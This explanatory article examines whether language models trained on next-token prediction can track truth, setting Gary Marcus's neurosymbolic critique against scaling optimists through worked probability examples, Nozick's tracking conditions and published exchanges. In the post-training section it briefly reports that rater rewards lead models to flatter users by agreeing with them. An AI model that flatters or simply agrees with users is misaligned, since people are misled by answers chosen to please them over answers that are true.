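# Can next-token predictors track truth? The dispute between Gary Marcus and scaling optimists

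## Next-token prediction and what tracking truth means

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on these models, can answer questions, write software and prove theorems, but they sometimes state falsehoods confidently. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, argues that the design is at fault because a system that predicts text has no mechanism for separating true from false, so AI needs a different architecture. Scaling optimists, a loose name for people who expect present methods to keep improving, answer that larger models, better feedback and modest additions will fix the problem. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "the problem". Clarifying what they disagree about requires some knowledge of how the models work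 and a definition of what it would mean for a model to track the truth.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Language models read and produce text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Given any stretch of text, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage, each given the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole passage.

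Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a model might compute these probabilities for the next token: Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.05, "a" 0.04 (as in "a planned city"), and 0.06 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. The numbers are invented, and the example treats each city name as a single token.

The network produces only that list, and a separate step, called sampling, picks one token from it. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length 1 cut into pieces, each as long as the probability of its token. Here the dart lands on Canberra 60% of the time and on Sydney 25% of the time. The program adds the chosen token to the text, the network computes a new list for the longer text, and the process repeats. This is next-token prediction, or autoregressive generation. If the program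 picks Sydney, every later token depends on a text that already names Sydney as the capital, and the most likely continuation may well be about the city's harbour.

Engineers can adjust the probabilities before the model picks a token. Setting the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises Canberra to about 84% and cuts Sydney to about 15%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Truncation removes the least probable tokens, because the risk of picking one adds up over a long text. In Aboulalaâ's example, implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, so a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. All these adjustments favour whatever was already probable, so they help with Canberra but would hurt on any question where the popular mistake was the most probable answer.

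### What pretraining rewards

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers fit the network to a very large body of text. The network computes probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them) to make the token that really came next a little more probable. The score is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives the example that a probability of 0.99 on the right token produces a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.51 produces 0.67, and a probability of 0.01 produces 4.6. The result of pretraining is called a base model.

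In that last calculation, "right" means matching what came next in the document. Suppose the sentence about Australia appears ten times in the training text, in otherwise indistinguishable contexts, and seven writers put Canberra while three put Sydney. If the model gives Canberra a probability q and Sydney the remainder, its average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39, more than twice as high. If seven writers had put Sydney and three Canberra, the best value of q would be 0.3. The best value depends on how often the writers put each city, not on which one is the capital. Aboulalaâ makes the general point that, for a language model, "no term in its objective refers to the world".

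Lopez-Paz concludes that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Improbable things happen every day, such as someone winning a lottery. If a training text repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a model fitted to it will produce Berlin, which satisfies its training objective.

Truth affects next-token prediction because it affects what people write. People write that Paris is the capital of France because it is. True statements also tend to agree with one another, while errors vary. Everyone who multiplies 17 by 24 correctly writes 408, but people who make mistakes write 398, 418 or some other number. A network that has learned to multiply can predict all the correct answers, including answers to problems that were not in its training data, but it would have to memorise random errors one by one.

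Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured the strength of this pull towards the truth by training small networks from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution his error generator could have written. The summing matters because a model that merely copies frequencies gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half among the wrong ones. The correct solution is then more probable than any single wrong one, even though the model has no overall bias towards correct solutions. On the summed measure, such a model scores exactly 50%.

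A network of 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the wrong solutions contained random errors, while smaller networks showed no preference on the same problems. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the advantage disappeared and did not return in networks of up to 3 billion parameters. The networks also showed no preference for the truth in ordinary prose. After Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, they favoured the original paragraph in slightly under half of the comparisons. They did favour the truth over one false rule that was constructed differently, for reasons he could not identify. He had expected to show that networks prefer truth because it compresses better, but his two experiments on that point measured something else, and he withdrew the claim.

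These networks are tiny and work mostly on artificial sums, so the percentages are little guide to how a commercial chatbot would perform, but the pattern is still informative. Prediction modestly favours truth over disorganised error but gives it no reliable advantage over consistent error, such as popular misconceptions and propaganda. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that even with flawless training text, next-token prediction still produces errors on facts that appear in the text only once.

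### Post-training, and some terms for error

Before releasing a base model as a chatbot, developers post-train it with examples of good answers, human or automatic ratings, and rewards for passing tests. A common method maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the earlier model. In Aboulalaâ's version, the ideal result multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Before post-training, Canberra leads Sydney in the example by 2.4 to 1. With a reward of 1 for Canberra, 0 for Sydney and β at 0.5, the lead grows to about 18 to 1. If the raters thought Sydney was correct and rewarded it instead, the formula would put Sydney ahead by about 3 to 1. Post-training can therefore reward truth, but only as far as the source of the reward can detect it. A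 proof checker identifies valid proofs very well. Human raters also reward agreement and a confident manner, and *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes the resulting flattery as accurate tracking of the wrong target.

Hallucination is the usual word for a plausible false statement presented as fact, though Marcus prefers confabulation. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The expected answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. *Truthful AI* (2021), a report on standards for AI honesty, adopts a minimal, common-sense view on which a statement is true if things are as it states. This view is enough to judge claims about capitals and acronyms.

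Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of a hundred claims, about eighty of them are true. Aboulalaâ insists on separating a language model's calibration about which token comes next from its calibration about whether an assertion is true. Pretraining pushes towards the first kind. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.25 after "The capital of Australia is" is perfectly calibrated on tokens if a quarter of such sentences continue that way, even though Sydney is not the capital. Post-training tends to disrupt even token calibration, because it concentrates probability on the responses that earned rewards without a matching gain in accuracy.

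Abstention means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. Its value depends on how the answers are scored. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test on which a blank always earns zero and a wild guess might earn a point. To abstain at the right moments, a system needs the second kind of calibration, a usable estimate of whether its answer would be true.

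### What it means to track the truth

The phrase "tracking the truth" comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who published his theory of knowledge in 1981. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged version, asks what separates knowing something from merely being right about it. He requires that a proposition p is true, that the person believes p, and two further conditions:

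- if p were not true, the person would not believe p;
- if p were true, the person would believe p.

A belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth. The first condition excludes beliefs that are true by luck. Suppose you have excellent evidence that a colleague in your office owns a Ford. He has sold it, but a stranger in the office owns one. Your belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true, but you would have believed it just as firmly if the stranger had not been there. Nozick uses a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman to defend the second condition, which looks redundant because p is already true and the person already believes it. A dictator is killed, the first editions report it, and then all the newspapers falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. He would have given up the belief like everybody else if he had seen a later edition,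 so he kept it only by chance.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) explains both conditions in terms of close possible worlds, meaning situations reasonably similar to the real one. The conditions also apply to a given method of forming the belief. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, for example, one condition is that if p were false, the person would not believe it by that method. Nozick himself pointed out that, as a theory of knowledge, this allows someone to know "p and q" without knowing q, and many philosophers reject the theory for that reason. The dispute about language models needs only the idea of tracking, so it does not depend on whether the theory of knowledge is correct.

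Defining tracking by what a system asserts, rather than what it believes, avoids the separate controversy over whether language models believe anything. A system tracks the truth about p if, given the same question and run in the same way, it would assert p if p were true and would not assert p if p were false. Because sampling is random, "would" must mean "with high probability". Both conditions are necessary. A program that answers "I don't know" to every question never asserts a falsehood, but it doesn't track the truth because it never asserts p when p is true either.

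Whether a model's output would change with a fact depends on when the fact changes. If Australia had chosen Melbourne as its permanent capital a century ago, encyclopedias would list Melbourne, and a model trained on them would give the same answer. But if the government moved to Melbourne next week, a model that had already been trained would still produce Canberra when working from its parameters alone. Reynolds distinguishes derivative answerability, which a model inherits when the people who wrote its training text checked and corrected their work, from live answerability, which requires a current route from the facts to the output. His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory instrument can produce it because of the lead in the sample, whereas a text-only model can produce it because similar reports contain similar numbers. The model's output would be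 the same if the sample held twice as much lead. Access to search or to the instrument's readings can open a live route, provided the system uses the results.

Inherited tracking is also stronger for some facts than for others. Thousands of independent writers would have to be wrong before a model got the capital of France wrong. A village mayor's date of birth is perhaps recorded on only one page, so a single typing error would be enough to mislead the model, and a world with one more typing error is very close to ours. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, an essay from the time of the Claude 3 models, describes the inheritance similarly. It says that when a model answers at once, the answer generally depends on what people wrote in relevant documents and on how closely those documents resemble the sources that led to truthful answers in later training, rather than on weighing evidence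 at the time. When the model writes out its reasoning first, the essay adds, those steps are more likely to determine the answer.

### Three questions

Arguments about whether language models "know" what is true often conflate three questions: how often the output is true, whether the network's internal activity contains a signal that separates true statements from false ones, and whether that signal controls the output. Researchers can answer the first by counting true and false outputs. They usually investigate the second with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the network's internal activity. To test the third, they change the signal and see whether the output changes.

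An error can be detected without being corrected. Reynolds describes a thermometer connected to an independent monitor that correctly raises an alert whenever the readings drift. Everyone ignores the alerts, so the readings stay wrong.

Four imaginary systems show how the answers can differ. Each system takes two quizzes, and in each quiz it must label 100 statements true or false. In the first quiz 90 of the statements are true, and in the second 10 are. System A labels everything true. System B has an excellent internal signal but repeats the opinion of its user, who is right 60% of the time. System C also has an excellent signal and bases its labels on it. System D bases its labels on a poor signal.

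| System | Correct, first quiz | Correct, second quiz | Accuracy of internal signal | Correct on first quiz after an experimenter reverses the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always "true" | 90 | 10 | no signal | no signal to reverse |
| B: repeats the user | 60 | 60 | 95% | 60 |
| C: reports a good signal | 95 | 95 | 95% | 5 |
| D: reports a poor signal | 60 | 60 | 60% | 40 |

A scores nearly as well as C on the first quiz, and its weakness shows only when the facts change. B and D have identical scores on both quizzes, so counting correct labels can't distinguish them, but they need different repairs. B's developers could raise its score to 95 by connecting the output to a signal the network already has, and better feedback might accomplish this. D's network has no better signal, so its developers must first find a way to build one or supply it from outside.

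## Marcus's argument and the case for scale and feedback

Marcus thinks a language model resembles System D, while scaling optimists expect training to produce a good internal signal of truth and expect rewards to connect that signal to the output. Both positions are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the two sides developed them largely in blog posts replying to each other.

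### Marcus's premises

Marcus makes the argument below in two essays, though not as a numbered proof. The first step comes from *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) and the other four from *Humans versus Machines*.

1. A language model has no explicit store of facts that it can consult and update.
2. Its true and false statements come from the same process, which reconstructs the words that are likely in a given context.
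3. No step in that process checks the result.
4. The way the model generalises from its training text would produce some errors even if every sentence in that text were true.
5. Reliable AI therefore needs a different structure, in which facts are "first-class citizens". The phrase comes from programming, where it describes anything a program can store, pass around and operate on directly.

Marcus says language models lack a world model, which he defines as a persistent, updatable internal representation of some set of things. A video game has one because its program records where each character stands and what the character carries, and updates the record after every move. Even an ant keeps a running estimate of its position as it wanders, which lets it walk straight home. Marcus asks where in a language model a user could find all its information about a particular person, and what procedure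 updates that information when something new comes in. In a database, the user could point to a record and to the command that changes it. A language model may give the population of Togo correctly, but nobody can open the network and point to the entry. Marcus grants that researchers found something like a world model in a network that played the board game Othello, but in 2025 he knew of no other solid case.

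Marcus and the scaling optimists disagree about whether knowledge must be explicit to be reliable. Hardly anyone claims that a language model contains an explicit database, but the absence of one does not settle that question.

Marcus says a language model produces true and false statements by the same process, which he compares to Mad Libs, a party game in which players fill in the blanks in a story. The template might be "[person] is a [nationality] [profession] known for [work]", and the model fills each blank with words that tend to occur near the others. A thermometer also produces its correct and incorrect readings by a single process, and its readings still track the temperature, so a shared process doesn't show that a model's output is insensitive to truth. But it means a model can produce a falsehood without malfunctioning, and so without warning.

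The claim that nothing checks the output matters more to the argument. It is true of the bare sampling loop, which never compares the growing sentence with any source. But a model can write out a check before it answers, although that check comes from the same process whose reliability is in doubt. Developers can also connect the model to a search engine, and Marcus calls web search a partial workaround.

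The claim about generalisation goes back to experiments that Marcus published in 1998. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) illustrates it with a small network that has to copy binary numbers. During training the network sees 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each paired with itself. A person would conclude that the output always equals the input and answer 1111 when given 1111. The network typically answers 1110. All the training numbers end in 0, and each output digit has its own connections, so the network learns to output 0 as the last digit whatever the input. What it learns about copying the first digit does not carry over to the last. Adding layers or units did not help.

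A conventional program avoids this mistake because the programmer writes the rule with a variable. The rule f(x) = x covers 1111 whether or not anyone has tried that number. Marcus calls this symbol manipulation and lists four ingredients: variables, the values they can take, bindings that attach a value to a variable, and operations that work the same way for every value.

The copying example does not transfer directly to current language models, because they use the transformer, a design that applies the same parameters at every position in a text and so is better placed to extend a rule from one position to another. Marcus also notes that the result depends on how one sets up the problem. The copying example still shows that a network can fit all its training data with a rule nobody intended, and that the mistake appears only on unfamiliar cases. Kalai and colleagues' proof about facts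 that appear once in error-free training text supports Marcus's fourth premise for rare facts. Neither argument shows that errors on common facts must persist, or that a system with explicit facts would make fewer errors.

### Henrietta and Harry Shearer

Marcus's favourite example is a pet chicken. Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings* reports that Tim Spalding asked ChatGPT to write a biography of Marcus that mentioned his pet. The chatbot wrote that Marcus had a chicken named Henrietta, but he has no chicken. Marcus's *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* (2024) points out that an illustrator named Gary Oswalt worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and suggests that the model confused the two Garys.

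That explanation is a guess, since nobody traced how the network produced the sentence. The request also assumed that Marcus had a pet. A truthful answer would have been that the model had no information about one, so the example mainly shows a failure to abstain. More text about Marcus might not have helped, because biographies rarely mention that someone has no pet.

In Marcus's second example, missing information can't explain the errors. Harry Shearer, an American actor born and raised in Los Angeles, voices many characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bass player Derek Smalls in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. In May 2025 he sent Marcus a biography of himself from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. As Marcus recounts in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, the biography was right about *The Simpsons* and about Shearer playing the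 bassist, but it called him British, gave his character's name as David Stanhill and connected him with the film *Jaws*. Thousands of web pages discuss Shearer and where he grew up, and the first page of his Wikipedia entry would have corrected the nationality.

Marcus argues that because many actors, comedians and musicians are British, Shearer's name occupies a region of the network's internal space where the words "British actor" often follow. This is plausible, since a model that simply repeated the most common statement about Shearer would have called him American. But Marcus didn't inspect the network here either, and AI Overviews also draws on search results, so the fault may lie in how the system chose or summarised pages. The error is good evidence that having the correct information available does not guarantee a correct answer, but it doesn't show how often such errors happen.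 Marcus says that ChatGPT may call Shearer British one day and American the next, depending on small details of the context.

### What he wants to build instead

Marcus's proposal is older than language models. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) argued that human thought depends on symbol manipulation and that neural networks without it would be unreliable in particular ways. Some of his evidence came from a 1999 experiment in which he and his colleagues found that seven-month-olds could recognise the pattern in "la ta ta" and extend it to entirely new syllables. The book also discussed how people keep track of individuals as their properties change. Marcus dates his warnings about hallucination to this book.

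Marcus has long favoured combining networks with rules. In 1992 he and the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed that children learn the English past tense with a rule for regular verbs (add *-ed*) and a network-like memory for irregular ones. *Rebooting AI* (2019), which he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, recommends starting with systems that represent time, space, causality, objects and people, and then adding reasoning and learning.

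*The Next Decade in AI* turned the proposal into four parts:

- a hybrid architecture that joins learning from data to symbol manipulation;
- a large body of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal, such as the fact that liquid usually escapes from a broken bottle;
- methods of reasoning with that knowledge;
- cognitive models, meaning records of the people and things in a situation that the system updates as the situation changes.

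One of his tests of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, shows what these parts are for. He described someone who had taken clothes to the dry cleaner's the day before and had not collected them, then asked where the clothes were. GPT-2 continued with "at my mom's house". A system of the kind he wants would create a record for the clothes with the dry cleaner's as their location, leave it unchanged because nobody had collected them, and read the answer from it. If a later sentence mentioned that a friend had picked the clothes up, the system would change the location, and its answer would change.

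A neural network would still do much of the learning, though Marcus is not certain that present-day deep learning will continue to fill this role. But answers would depend on records that people and programs can find, inspect and correct. Errors would be easier to fix, but the records could still be wrong. If someone entered Shearer as British, the system would call him British until someone fixed the entry. People must also decide what to record and keep it up to date, which Marcus acknowledges is laborious. Wikipedia, his example of a good and regularly updated model of the world, relies on a large number of editors.

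His later essays apply the same proposal to newer systems. He has since described his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" as an argument that scaling language models alone would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) expected the systems that came after chatbots to be hybrids. A neurosymbolic system joins a neural network to explicit rules, databases, programs or logical checkers. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that the industry had begun to prove him right. That December, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he called language models useful but said they would probably never deliver the revolution their developers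 had promised.

In April 2026 Marcus called Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a vindication of neurosymbolic AI. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes leaked source code in which a 3,167-line component matches patterns using conventional if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He concluded that Anthropic had not trusted a language model with this task. In May, Marcus (2026) wrote that he sees such tools as proof of what he has argued for 30 years.

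If Claude Code counts as neurosymbolic, much of what optimists would call a modest addition is also the change of architecture that Marcus wanted. That brings the two sides closer but weakens the claim, because nearly all software contains if-then rules, and rules that control a program need not contain facts about the world. Marcus counts only the first of his four parts as achieved. Claude Code therefore supports the view that language models work better inside conventional software, but it doesn't test whether facts need an explicit store.

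### Failures that shrink with size

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought Marcus was mistaking temporary failures for permanent limits. In *My Bet*, published in June 2022, he took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in one of Marcus's essays and gave them to an advanced version of GPT-3, its much larger successor. The newer model passed between five and seven, depending on how strictly he marked, including one that asked where to find clothes left at the dry cleaner's. He also tried similar questions with different details, in case OpenAI had corrected the published examples by hand. He then ran six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in an article by Marcus and Davis, and gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6.

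Alexander thought some of the failures were caused by the wording of the questions. Marcus had expected a model to continue "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "English", because Trenton is in New Jersey. Both GPT-2 and the newer GPT-3 wrote "Spanish". Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other in English that they speak fluent English, so someone who mentions being fluent probably means another language. When he wrote "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", the model continued with "English". A poor answer to a completion test can therefore be a good prediction of what a writer would say, so it doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

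In a second post, Alexander turned to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that more parameters, data and computation will bring the missing abilities without a basic redesign. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. On these numbers, a network 100,000 times smaller than the brain could reason a little, and one 1,000 times smaller could reason noticeably better. He saw no reason to conclude that a brain-sized network would fail. If GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, he asked, why shouldn't some later version solve 100%? Marcus had not named a kind of problem that such models could never solve.

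Alexander also doubts that people have a separate faculty for modelling the world. He suspects that the brain begins by predicting simple patterns and adds layers of abstraction until some of them behave roughly like logic. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Children that age make many mistakes even though no part of their brain is missing, so Alexander concluded that mistakes alone don't show that a mechanism is missing. One child is a tiny sample, but enough for that limited conclusion. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-3 reached its answers the same way the child did.

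Alexander also cites interviews that the psychologist A. R. Luria conducted with Uzbek peasants in the Soviet Union. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander treats this as evidence that people learn formal reasoning from their culture. But the man's answer also shows that someone can do poorly on logic puzzles and still take great care about the truth. He declined to assert what he had no way of knowing, which language models often fail to do.

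Alexander was close to 50% confident that scaling would work. He complained that Marcus wrote as though the evidence had already ruled it out.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that larger models had been trained on more examples of how people use words but still had no model of what the words describe. In a conversation at the World Science Festival, he said it was always obvious that more data would help the models approximate how people use words but would not be enough for AGI.

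He also reported Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the questions the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed questions on which the newer one had become worse. Because sampling is random, this method can show an improvement where there is none. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It will fail about 40 on the first attempt. If it tries those 40 again, it will get about 24 right, so its score on them will rise from 0% to 60% even though the model has not changed. When Davis ran the full set of questions from the article he had written with Marcus, he found a much smaller improvement, with fewer absurd answers but some new mistakes.

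Marcus and Davis also had a selection problem, because they went looking for failures. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so they relied on about 150 examples run through someone else's account. Failures collected this way can show that a model is unreliable, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

The exchange did not settle what evidence would refute either side. Marcus predicted that GPT-4 might take three paragraphs to break instead of one, but would still have no genuine causal model of the world. If any remaining failure proves that this model is missing, and every corrected failure shows that the rest will be corrected too, neither side could be refuted. Both men also offered dated bets or probabilities, which are easier to check than claims that rely on the word "qualitative".

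### What prediction and feedback might teach

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, argued in 2023 that to predict the next token well enough, a network must understand the reality that led someone to write it. He gave the example of a detective about to name the culprit at the end of a novel. Word frequencies would be little help in predicting the name, but a network that had followed the clues would have a good chance. He describes pretraining text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text" in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025).

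How much a network gains from following the clues depends on how well it already predicts everything else. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens, and understanding the plot raises the probability of the culprit's name from 0.1 to 0.9. The log loss on that token falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average loss over the novel falls by only 0.00002. A small network can gain far more by learning grammar and common phrases. Once a larger network has learned those, the remaining gains come from rarer and harder regularities. Scaling optimists therefore have a reason to expect understanding to improve with size, though this doesn't establish how large a network must be before it learns a particular fact.

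The argument also concerns what the network represents rather than what it asserts. The reality behind a sentence includes its author's beliefs and motives, so a network predicting a conspiracy theorist's next sentence should produce the conspiracy theory, even if it has an excellent internal model of what really happened. Sutskever's argument could be entirely right and we could still get System B, which has a good signal but repeats somebody else's opinion.

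Optimists expect feedback to close this gap because it changes the target of training. In current reinforcement learning, as Sutskever describes it, developers give the model a problem, the model may take thousands of steps to produce a solution, and a grader scores the result. Training then uses the score to make every step in a good attempt more likely. Suppose a model sometimes recalculates before answering an arithmetic problem, and is right 80% of the time when it does and 60% when it does not. Rewarding correct answers will make recalculation more common, even though no programmer wrote a checking step. If models learn to check themselves this way, Marcus's claim that nothing checks the output is no longer true of them, although they still generate one token at a time.

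How well a model learns to check its answers still depends on its training. Arithmetic suits the method because a program can grade every answer, but few developers have a reliable grader for obscure biographical facts. A model that learns to check its arithmetic might not learn to check its claims about Harry Shearer. Marcus noted in 2025 that o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, hallucinated more than some of its predecessors.

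By November 2025 Sutskever no longer thought that scale was enough. In the interview with Patel he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research. The supply of text for pretraining is finite, and he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He was puzzled that models could do so well on hard tests and still fail at simple work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. One explanation he offered was that developers choose training tasks that resemble the published tests. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practises for only 100. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that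 scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

Sutskever comes close to Marcus's diagnosis when he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", but he does not accept Marcus's remedy. He wants better learning methods, including wider use of value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something has gone wrong without finishing the game. When Patel suggested that such estimates might be too hard to learn, Sutskever replied that there is nothing deep learning can't do. His change of mind therefore counts against the view that scale is sufficient, but it does not support the view that facts need symbols.

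### The comparison with human memory

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, argues that confabulation makes language models more like people. In a talk that Marcus quotes in his reply, Hinton pointed out that networks store weights, the numbers on their connections, rather than their training text, and generate text from those weights. He said people also confabulate all the time. He teasingly gave Marcus as an example, accusing him of making up an account of how neural networks work.

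Hinton's comparison rests on the common view in psychology that people rebuild memories each time they recall them. One of his illustrations is John Dean, a White House lawyer who testified in 1973 about the Watergate cover-up without knowing that President Nixon had taped their meetings. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with the tapes. Dean had got many details wrong, including who said what and when, but he was right about the cover-up. The same process produced his true and false recollections, and his testimony was still valuable evidence. This is a good reply to the claim that a system can't track truth if the same process produces both its true and false statements.

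Marcus answers that similar errors can have different causes. People lie, misremember, fail to think or take drugs, and he sees none of these in the statistical process that produces a model's falsehoods. He also thinks the errors themselves differ. Forgetting where he put his car keys is unlike inventing a chicken, and he says he has never met anyone who made up something like Henrietta except as a joke. As for storage, he says he meant "pastiche" as an analogy and that models can sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text. The *New York Times* presented a hundred examples of this in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

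Marcus's claim about human invention is too strong as a general rule. Some patients, often after brain damage, sincerely fill gaps in their memory with invented events, which neurologists call confabulation. These patients arguably help his case, though, because one leading explanation is that they can no longer monitor what they recall. Healthy people also reconstruct memories, but they can often tell a vague impression from a clear one, hesitate, or look something up. If this explanation of confabulation is right, the important difference between people and language models would be in monitoring, which developers might improve through training or a change of design.

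Marcus adds that human error is the wrong standard for AI. People want AI to reason reliably, and nobody wants it to lie or suffer from psychiatric disorders, so human mistakes do not excuse the machine's. This is fair if the aim is a trustworthy tool. It matters less to someone who is deciding whether to ask a chatbot or a colleague and needs to know which is wrong more often.

### Other positions

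Some critics of language models reject Marcus's neurosymbolic remedy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, also thinks that systems that only predict text are inadequate, partly because their errors accumulate as they write. But he has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to Scientific American. In the same article, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, says that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten attempts to build in human knowledge.

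Marcus replied in 2020 that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, were closed problems with a limited range of situations. Interpreting a news story is open-ended, and so was the Apollo 13 engineers' task of improvising a repair to the spacecraft's air filter. This reply has weakened since, because language models now handle many open-ended tasks without hand-built knowledge. Marcus can still argue that these models are unreliable, and reliability was always his main requirement. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus still reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs, and point to persistent difficulties with reliable symbolic reasoning.

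The linguist Emily Bender raises a more basic objection about meaning. She co-wrote a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to what they mean. In her view, training on the form of language alone does not teach a system what the words refer to. In a 2024 paper and the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a model's errors because it suggests an occasional lapse. They prefer "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, does not care what the truth is. The term describes a base model well, since truth is not part of its training target. Whether it also describes a model that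 developers have rewarded for correct answers depends on whether the rewards made its output sensitive to truth.

Steven Pinker, Marcus's former co-author, separated two questions that are often treated as one in the debate. Aaronson published Pinker's essay, along with a reply, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). The first question is whether the human mind works like GPT-3, and Pinker was confident that it does not. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak fairly well after three years. The second is whether engineers can build better AI by enlarging such models. Pinker doubted it, but noted that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as aeroplanes do. Much of the argument between Hinton and Marcus is about the first question, and answering it would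 not tell us whether a language model can become reliable.

Pinker also thought that "general intelligence" was too vague to be a goal. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI, replied that a computer simulating Albert Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed would count as superintelligent on any sensible definition. He argued that whether anyone could build one was therefore a question for engineers. Pinker answered that a scientist who thought a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster, because experiments would not speed up. His point also applies to truth tracking, since a system can't know the lead content of a sample until someone measures it, however well the system reasons.

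Aaronson expected the engineering question to become much clearer by 2030. He suggested watching whether larger models develop effective representations of the world and themselves, avoid contradicting themselves, produce original proofs and scientific hypotheses, and reject absurd premises, an ability that would have prevented the Henrietta error.

### What each side should expect to find

Neither side has published a list of the results it would count for or against its view. The expectations below follow from their arguments.

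| Kind of evidence | What Marcus's argument predicts | What the optimists' argument predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical results | Prediction produces errors that more data can't remove | The proofs apply to bare prediction or forced answers, and leave room for feedback and abstention |
| Inspection of networks | No stable, updatable record of facts, and at best a patchy signal of truth | A signal of truth that becomes more dependable as networks grow |
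| Controlled tests | Models break familiar rules and misstate well-documented facts when the context changes | Such failures become rarer in larger models, and some come from badly worded questions |
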